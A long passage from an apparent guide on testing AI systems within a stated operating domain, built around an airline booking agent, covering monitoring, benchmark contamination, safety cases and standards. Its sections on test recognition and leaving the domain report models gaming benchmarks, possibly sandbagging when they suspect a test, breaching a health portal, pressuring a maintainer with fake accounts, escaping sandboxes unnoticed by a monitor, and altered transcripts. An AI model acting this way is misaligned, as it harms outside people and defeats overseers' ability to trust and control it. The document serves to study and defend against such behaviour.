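### Monitoring the domain and logging unfamiliar situations

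A system in use should check whether it is still inside its domain. For some conditions, such as the language of a message or the age of the seat data, a simple comparison with the permitted values is enough.

Some conditions matter only in combination. For automated valet parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a Bayesian network, a graph that links conditions and outcomes by probabilities. While the car drives, the network combines current readings, such as fog and light, with the uncertainty in the obstacle detector and its data. It then estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could slow down when the estimate is low or too uncertain to be useful.

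A monitor like this can only track conditions that somebody has listed. It also checks one car at a time, so it could miss a problem like the San Francisco backlog, where a single dark signal was not unusual. The airline should also monitor the total number of transfers. At 120 an hour, it would expect ten in five minutes. An alarm set at 22 would go off by chance about once every five days if requests arrived steadily around the clock. If the booking tool failed and every customer needed a transfer, the alarm would go off within half a minute of the first one.

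Logs should preserve enough detail to replay a request, including the conversation, the data the tools returned and the version of the agent. Staff can look for unfamiliar situations among transfers, corrected bookings and requests that fit none of the listed types. They also need to read a random sample of the logs, because an agent can mishandle a new situation without leaving any sign that it was unusual. A growing business will keep finding unfamiliar situations. As Waymo expands to 15 US cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

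Each new case should become a test case, along with variations on it. But once the developers have seen a case, the airline should keep it out of the tests that measure how the agent handles unfamiliar situations. The airline can also use the logs to update its estimate of how many kinds of request it has yet to see.

### When a change voids earlier results

Some of the old evidence remains valid after some changes, so the airline does not have to repeat every test after each change. It can draw up a table like this one before the first release.

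| Change | Earlier results that still apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | None, without separate evidence that the new model is no worse | Repeat all the tests with a fresh random sample |
| Developers change one tool or instruction | Uncertain, because the change may affect other requests | Repeat the sweep and all past failures, draw a fresh random sample, then release in stages |
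| Customers send more requests in German | The failure rate for each language, if the requests are otherwise similar | Recalculate the overall rate with the new shares |
| The airline adds Portuguese to the domain | Those for the old domain, if the agent is otherwise unchanged | Test requests in Portuguese |
| A new policy version comes into force | Those for tickets under the old rules | Update the domain and test the new rules |
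| The number of requests doubles | Failure rates for single requests | Replay a busy hour to test the queue |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. The update that caused Waymo's school-bus problem changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and a team that repeated only the tests of those predictions could have missed the problem. A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers. The airline can check for this by running the same small set of requests every day and investigating any lasting change in the results.

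Narrowing the domain is often the quickest response to a failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which its cars might meet flooded higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A limit like this covers only the conditions it names. In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

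A developer that has restricted its system's operating domain needs new evidence before widening it again. Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 because, according to NHTSA, its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. By the end of July, it had updated the software and was about to return to freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off the state's freeways after new encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A developer in this position should treat the return as a new release, start with a few cars, and count how many construction zones they pass through correctly before adding the rest.

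## What further testing cannot settle

Running more cases makes an estimated failure rate more precise. It does not help if the system has learned the test, behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, or causes harm outside the domain while passing every case inside it. For a general-purpose model, there may also be no stated domain from which to draw the cases.

### Training towards the test

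Contamination occurs when a system's training data include the test cases or their answers. Developers can also optimise for a test without having its cases, for instance by training on thousands of similar ones. Both are hard to prevent because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, anything precise enough to turn into a benchmark can also be trained for. Some leading evaluation platforms are also used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts.

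*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found unusually direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gave four of these models some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions. One of these included the original typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

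When the study marked every reproduced case as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is rough because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having memorised them, and it may have memorised others that it did not reproduce.

The evidence about finished agents is less direct. The same study compared 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. Success fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drop does not prove that developers trained towards the originals.

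Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to know rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden grading tests. According to a model grader, it stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When researchers separately asked it to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mentioned none. Choral voices have conventional ranges, so this could reflect musical knowledge, but that would not explain the difference between the two models.

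Customer-service agents also do much worse when a familiar test changes. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, and the success rates of five models fell from 84–90% to 42–64%. An airline choosing a supplier should therefore not rely on the published score. The drop does not measure contamination, because misleading suggestions can also hurt a model that has never seen the task.

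The automatic check in τ-bench can mistake inaction for a correct refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks. Training on that score would reward inaction, and new cases graded by the same rule would have the same fault. The airline can check its own tests by running a do-nothing agent through them and investigating every pass.

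### How far hidden and fresh cases help

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five routes, according to which remedies fail to stop it. Keeping the test cases private prevents only the first. The table gives an example of each route for the airline.

| Route | What reaches the system | Airline example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The test case | The supplier trains on published airline tasks | Keeping the cases private |
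| **Derivative** | The material behind the case | The airline bases a case on a published complaint that includes the settlement | Tracking sources, and writing cases that combine several |
| **Temporal** | The outcome of an event | A case asks for the best rebooking in a storm, and the training data record which flights ran | Using events from after the end of training |
| **Distributional** | The general pattern | Developers train on thousands of conversations from the same template | Changing details without changing the skill required |
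| **Acquired** | The answer, during the test | The agent finds the expected booking in a test folder | Isolating the test and reading the logs |

Coding tests show how soon a replacement for a flawed test can prove flawed itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that widely used test increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the published fix instead of deriving one. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the code history and restricted internet access.

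DeepSWE, released in 2026, separated models much more clearly than SWE-bench Pro did. VentureBeat reports that scores spanned 70 percentage points on DeepSWE and 30 on SWE-bench Pro, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. Harder tasks may explain some of that drop. By November, DeepSWE had itself become a familiar test, and DeepSeek and Kimi scored 13 to 16 points higher on it than on altered versions. A new public test may therefore stay informative for only a few months.

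The airline is better placed than a benchmark's publisher because its customers write new cases every day. Requests that arrive after the supplier has finished training the model cannot be in its training data. The agent may still know the general pattern of such requests, but whether this matters depends on the claim. Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without the ability the score is supposed to measure. An agent that has practised thousands of ordinary flight changes and now handles them well has the ability the airline wants, but the same practice would undermine a claim about unfamiliar situations.

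To check whether a system relies on a pattern in the test cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing, before scoring, a set of changes that leave the required skill the same, such as new names and numbers. The evaluator then reports the results for the original and changed cases, with margins of error. A gap too large to be chance is evidence, though not proof, that the system relies on the pattern.

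Even fresh, private cases cannot protect a test from repeated attempts. Under the 600-test plan, an agent exactly at the airline's limit has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the developers submit ten such versions, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The airline should therefore set the number of attempts in advance. If it allows ten, each would need about 1,060 tests without a failure to keep the overall chance of accepting such an agent to about 5%.

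### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as intended.

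A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what its models do. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model's internal awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

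In a capability test, whether the system recognises that it is being tested matters less when it passes. Recognising the test does not give an agent the ability to calculate a fare difference, so a correct answer still shows that it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could fail on purpose.

The airline's claim is about how often the agent fails in use, so it is more exposed to this problem. Let a be the share of requests that the agent treats as tests, f_T its failure rate on those and f_N its failure rate on the rest. Then

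failure rate = a · f_T + (1 − a) · f_N.

Suppose the agent fails 0.2% of the requests it treats as tests and 0.8% of the requests it treats as real. If it treats 96% of test cases as tests, the airline will measure a failure rate of 0.22%. If it treats only 5% of real requests as tests, the failure rate in use will be 0.77%, well above the limit of 0.5%. Running ten times as many test cases would only make the 0.22% estimate more precise. If the agent failed equally often in both situations, it would not matter how often it recognised a test. The 96% comes from a quite different kind of test, so the airline should not assume that its agent recognises booking tests that often.

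The best reply is to make the tests resemble real use and measure how the agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Shadow mode is useful because the requests come from real customers. The airline can also run the same requests in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a passenger called "Test User", and one without. It would need about 2,200 requests in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.2% and 0.8%. This comparison measures only the effect of the signs that somebody thought to remove. If the agent recognises both versions as tests, the results will match even if it behaves differently in real use.

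Bad behaviour in a test counts even if the model thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, attacked real people during a security test. In simulated reruns of the test, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. If the airline's agent exposes a passenger's data, the airline should record a failure even if the agent's reasoning mentions a test.

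### Leaving the domain

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

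This run could have passed an evaluation that scored only the quality of the agent's research. A domain test usually checks how a system handles the requests it receives, but the breach concerns what else the system does while working on them. The test environment can also hide the problem. If the airline tests its agent with only a copy of the booking database, the agent has no other system to enter, so no number of correct bookings would show what it would do with wider access.

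AISI's July incident did come to light in a test, because the model, Mythos 5, had access to the internet. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off during the runs, so the 9-in-43 rate does not show how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

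The chance that a system leaves its domain during a task is

P(leaves) = P(tries to leave) × P(succeeds, if it tries).

The two factors need different evidence. To estimate the first, the airline can set tasks in which going out of bounds would be the easiest way to succeed. For example, a customer might need a refund while a staff member's login is in a file the agent can read. The airline should count every attempt to go out of bounds, including those that fail. As already noted, though, the agent may behave better when it suspects a test.

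Some evidence for the second factor can come from tests that don't involve the agent. The airline can write a program that uses the agent's login to try every prohibited action, such as issuing a refund, opening staff files or contacting an outside address. Every attempt should fail. AISI argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same principle makes sense for a deployed agent. However, the program can try only the routes that somebody has listed, and a capable agent may find others.

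Evidence about existing barriers can also become weaker as models become more capable. 凤凰网 reports an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards AISI had switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so stronger barriers may still make a monitor more effective.

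Evaluators can search logs for failures that the barriers missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had entered outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three incidents, then discovered that the search had left out some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. A search that finds no incidents is evidence only about the transcripts it covered, so evaluators need an accurate record of which ones those were. The agent must also be unable to edit the logs. Angulo and colleagues mention that an investigation of another July 2026 incident found altered transcripts.

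### Models with no stated domain

The airline can list what its agent may access because the job is narrow. A research agent that has to browse the web is harder to confine, and a general-purpose model may have no stated limits. Khlaaf argues that this lack of limits makes the model's risks "intractable" to evaluate. Risk depends on how likely a hazard is and how severe its effects would be, and both depend on the use. A wrong number might be a nuisance in a restaurant review but dangerous in a prescription. Since nobody can assess every conceivable use, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended one. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

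The case for general testing is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before most of its uses exist. Someone who wants to use the model to build a weapon also won't describe that operating domain in advance. Kapoor and colleagues add that capabilities a system shows today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, so testing its upper limits can give early warning where average scores would not.

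Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how such tests inform a release. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model for general use as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. It restricted Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to approved users.

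Outside evaluators also test general abilities before release. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based these views on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and points readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

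Khlaaf's objection is strongest against evaluating a model for every conceivable task, which these tests do not attempt. Anthropic's weapons threshold specifies a type of user, a task and a harmful result, so it resembles a small domain chosen for its severity. This makes the question manageable, but the answer is still not a failure rate and does not show how often anyone will attempt the task. If testers do not find an ability, they may only have failed to bring it out. Aviation offers some support for both sides. Regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, but they must also approve the complete design because a certified engine does not make an aircraft safe.

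Evaluating each deployment answers most of Khlaaf's objection for systems like the airline agent, because the deployment has an owner, a stated domain, an operating profile and a pass criterion. The airline could not learn from a supplier's weapons tests whether the agent charges the right fare.

Deployment evaluations do not replace the general tests. The airline's results cannot show whether the same model could help a criminal elsewhere, and people who run a downloaded model privately may never evaluate it. Some products also remain general after deployment. A chat assistant can have an operating profile without a stated domain, so its owner can estimate how often it fails from a random sample of recent requests. That estimate describes the recent mix of uses. If a million new users start asking for medical advice, the old average will be a poor guide to the answers they receive, and the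 owner will have no written boundary to show that the use has changed.

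## Reporting an evaluation and judging someone else's

Suppose the airline's agent fails one of the 1,000 requests in its random sample. This result supports the claim of at most one failure in 200 only if the sample resembles what customers will send, the graders marked the responses correctly, the agent behaves in use as it did in the test, and the airline deploys the version it tested. A report should give separate evidence for each of these assumptions, because a reader may accept some and doubt others.

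Safety engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The author divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a particular piece of evidence to support it. The author also records the assumptions, the known gaps and the findings that would defeat the argument. The same structure works for a system whose failures only cost money.

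The airline could support the claim that its sample resembles real requests by describing how staff drew the sample from the logs and comparing it with the following month's requests. A strike that changed the mix of requests would undermine this claim, but the failure rate for each kind of request might still hold. Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved and may collect only favourable evidence, so somebody else should try to refute the case.

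### A one-page report

All the results in this model report are invented.

| Item | Airline booking agent, version 4 |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Fails at most one request in 200, with 95% confidence |
| **Domain** | Version 1.3, with six conditions and 1,080 full combinations. No exclusions added since testing began |
| **Pass criteria** | Scoring table version 2, which the policy's owner approved before the first test |
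| **Failure rate** | 1 failure in 1,000 requests drawn at random from 60 days of logs, one run each: 0.1%, upper bound 0.47%. First attempt |
| **Severe failures** | No exposure of customer data in the same 1,000 requests: upper bound 0.3% |
| **Fallback** | 41 transfers to staff (4.1%), of which 12 were unnecessary (1.2%, upper bound 1.9%, limit 2%) |
| **Unfamiliar situations** | 92 created, 12 dropped because the domain was unclear. 6 failures in the other 80: 7.5%, upper bound 14% |
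| **Coverage, all tests** | 164 of 164 pairs (100%), 612 of 706 triples (87%), 238 of 1,080 full combinations (22%) |
| **Untested combinations** | 94 triples, listed in an appendix. One is a business ticket, in German, with the tool timing out |
| **Known gaps** | With the booking tool off in a busy hour, 82% of customers reached a person within ten minutes. The criterion was 95% |
| **Assumptions** | Customers keep sending a similar mix of requests, and the agent does not behave better when it recognises a test |
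| **The claim lapses if** | The model, instructions, tools, policy or domain change, or staff find ten or more failures in a monthly sample of 1,000 |

The upper bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval for the same single failure would run from 0.003% to 0.56%, and its upper end is above the airline's limit. Both calculations are correct, but only the one-sided bound addresses whether the rate is too high. The airline should choose the one-sided bound before testing and state in the report which kind it used.

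The result for unfamiliar situations shows how much the claim depends on a stable mix of requests. If a strike raised their share of requests from 2% to 7%, failures in these situations alone, at a rate of 7.5%, would exceed the limit, assuming the 80 created situations are about as hard as real ones.

The monthly alarm can also miss an agent that fails too often. An agent that failed twice as often as allowed would set it off in only 54% of months. False alarms are rare, since an agent exactly at the limit would set it off in about 3% of months. The airline could grade a larger sample or accept that it may take a few months to notice a problem.

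The evaluation report should include the failed busy-hour test even though it does not affect the main claim. A manager who reads about it might still launch the agent for a tenth of customers while the airline hires staff or adds a call-back service.

### What aviation guidance requires

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published detailed guidance in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It says the test data should cover the whole operating domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means the data reach every part of the domain, and representativeness means they follow the right distribution. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each, but leaves the size of the cells to the applicant. It says assessing completeness takes case-by-case expert judgement.

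The requirement that the applicant should evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" is ambiguous, though it looks more definite. For the airline, it could mean covering the 15 pairs of conditions or the 164 pairs of values. Every test sets all six conditions, so a single test would cover all the pairs of conditions. Only covering the pairs of values is useful, and an applicant should say that this is the reading used.

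EASA also requires a number called a generalisation bound, which limits how far performance in operation can differ from performance during development. One classical bound is

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. This would be useless to an airline with a limit of 0.5%, and large neural networks are far more flexible than this example. EASA acknowledges the problem and allows bounds based on a large test set instead, which is what the airline's random sample provides.

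The guidance is stricter about procedure. Applicants should set requirements for their statistical methods before using them, rather than justify their choice afterwards. For safety-related uses, no data point may appear in both the training and test data. If a poor result leads the developers to change the data or the model, they may need a new test set.

EASA has since proposed two documents. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, contains specifications that apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. A proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. EASA (2026) opened it for comment until 12 August. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA's summary for a September 2026 conference, however, lists only the first notice and still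 describes Issue 03 as proposed.

### Turning "representative" into a number

EASA gives no threshold for representativeness, so Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose their own in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They first considered the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA names, but found it unsuitable for large datasets because its statistic grows with the amount of data even when the mismatch stays the same. If the target is an even split between two values, two million records split 50.1% to 49.9% would fail the test, although the difference has no practical importance.

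They turned to other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of each value and Q(x) its share in the data. A perfect match gives 0. Stefani and colleagues call a result below 0.05 excellent, below 0.15 good, below 0.30 moderate and below 0.50 poor, and anything higher a failure. They describe these limits as engineering guidance and not as regulatory thresholds.

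A good score can hide a complete gap. The formula breaks down when a value never appears in the data, so Stefani and colleagues give such values a share of one in a million. Suppose 1% of the airline's customers write in German, the tests include no German at all, and the other languages have the right proportions. The divergence is then

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08,

which counts as good. If German made up 0.5% of requests, the score would be 0.04, or excellent. A reader therefore needs the list of missing values as well as the score.

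Representativeness and completeness can also conflict. Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first, then add data for missing combinations and repeat. But each rare combination they add makes the data less like real operation. The airline avoids this by using one set of tests for coverage and a separate random sample for the failure rate.

### Other standards and laws

Several documents apply to road vehicles. ISO 34505 (2025) covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. OASISS is a framework for judging whether a driving system's training and test data suit the area where it will operate. Its developers and Wayve, a self-driving company, announced it in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable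 safety framework* (2025).

The EU AI Act, which applies more widely, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's sales material helps determine that purpose, so advertising that an agent "handles any request" could undermine a carefully written domain. The Act's testing duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, which probably do not include an airline booking agent.

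In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

| Document | What the developer has to provide | Who chooses the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Coverage of the whole domain and all pairs, and a generalisation bound | The applicant chooses the cells, the "necessary level" and the size of the bound |
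| ISO 34505 | Test cases with an identifier, objective, inputs, steps, platform and expected result | The developer, since the section on coverage contains recommendations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for the datasets, a safety analysis and verification | The developer |
| OASISS | A measurement of gaps in the data, and an argument that any gaps are acceptable | The framework supplies the measures, and the developer argues that the result is good enough |
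| UL 4600 | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators to monitor in use | The developer sets the thresholds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and a declared level of accuracy | The provider, who has to suit them to the intended purpose |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Nothing compulsory | The evaluator |

None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate for all systems, which is reasonable because a tolerable rate for wrong baggage fees would be intolerable for collisions. Without such a limit, a buyer learns very little about how often a system fails from the claim that it "complies with ISO 34505". That standard sets requirements for simulation and traceability but only makes recommendations for coverage. ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving, similarly presents its metrics and collision-rate calculation as example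 solutions.

Leaving the numbers open can also leave developers unsure what to do. The safety consultancy exida (2025) says it can be unclear how to meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. It recommends identifying the factors in the data that affect the model's behaviour, then checking that the training and test sets cover their full range. OASISS is meant to address the same problem. According to MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, the details that matter can be as small as windscreen glare or worn lane markings.

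UL 4600's indicators are useful for any system because they link monitoring to specific claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that the linked claim may be false. The airline's ten failures in a monthly sample would be one example.

NIST's other 2026 guide, AI 800-3, is more helpful for interpreting results. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Future Ethics, summarising the guide, says that evaluators often confuse the two and calculate their margins of error for the wrong one. Repeating the same tasks adds little information about other tasks, so a very narrow margin of error on a few dozen tasks probably applies only to those tasks.

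NIST demonstrated a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between runs. Using 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often gave more precise margins of error than current techniques, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative benchmark. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document whose scope excludes the interpretation of results.

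### A procedure for reviewers

EASA suggests questions for aviation authorities to ask applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?", which reports often leave unanswered. The procedure below extends this approach to any domain evaluation. The early questions need only documents, while the later ones may need new tests, so a reviewer who gets a bad answer early can stop before running those tests.

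| Question | Answer that should cause concern | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. What exactly is the claim?** | "The agent is reliable", with no version, domain or rate | Try to describe a test result that would prove the claim false |
| **2. What is outside the domain?** | Nothing, or exclusions that followed failed tests | Compare the dates in the domain's version history with the test records, and count how many real requests the exclusions cover |
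| **3. What counts as a pass?** | Any transfer to a person, or whatever the graders found acceptable | Grade an agent that does nothing and one that transfers everyone, then regrade 150 passes |
| **4. Where did the cases come from?** | The developers picked them, or nobody knows | Compare the share of each kind of request with the logs |
| **5. How many separate cases were there, and how many attempts?** | A total that includes repeated runs, or only the last attempt | Count distinct cases, recalculate the upper bound and ask for the records of every attempt |
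| **6. Coverage of what?** | "100%" without a denominator | Recount from the list of tests and ask for the untested combinations |
| **7. How did it handle unfamiliar situations?** | Only a random part of the development data was held back | Create some changes privately, check that they are inside the domain and run them |
| **8. Do test results match real use?** | Nobody has compared them | Replay known failures, or run the agent in shadow mode |
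| **9. When does the claim lapse?** | Never, or "after major changes" | Compare the deployed version with the tested one and find out who watches the indicators |

In the third check, reviewing 150 passes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake if graders wrongly awarded 2% of passes. That sample is too small to confirm an error rate of at most 0.5%, but it will usually expose careless grading.

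Suppose a supplier offers the airline an agent with the claim "95% passed, full coverage". The claim fails the first question because it gives no version or domain. The supplier then sends the domain description and a list of tests. The list is the 20-test array that includes every pair of values, and the agent passed 19 of the tests.

Both halves of the claim are therefore true. The array covers all 164 pairs, but only 1.9% of the full combinations. Results from a covering array can't be used to estimate a failure rate, so the 95% does not estimate success in real use. Even if the supplier had drawn the 20 requests at random, one failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 22%. A random sample of 2,000 requests with 100 failures would give a much more precise estimate, but the upper bound would be 5.9%, still almost twelve times the airline's limit.

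The reviewer should also read the failed test. If the agent got a price wrong when a business customer cancelled in Spanish during a timeout, the failure may be rare in practice. If it gave out another passenger's details, the airline should reject this version whatever the percentage.

The array doesn't show whether the agent could meet the limit, because the agent may perform much better on ordinary requests than on these 20. The airline can find out by drawing 600 requests at random from its own logs and testing the agent on them, planning to accept no failures and to stop at the first. If the agent fails 5% of ordinary requests, there is a 99% chance that a failure will appear within the first 100.
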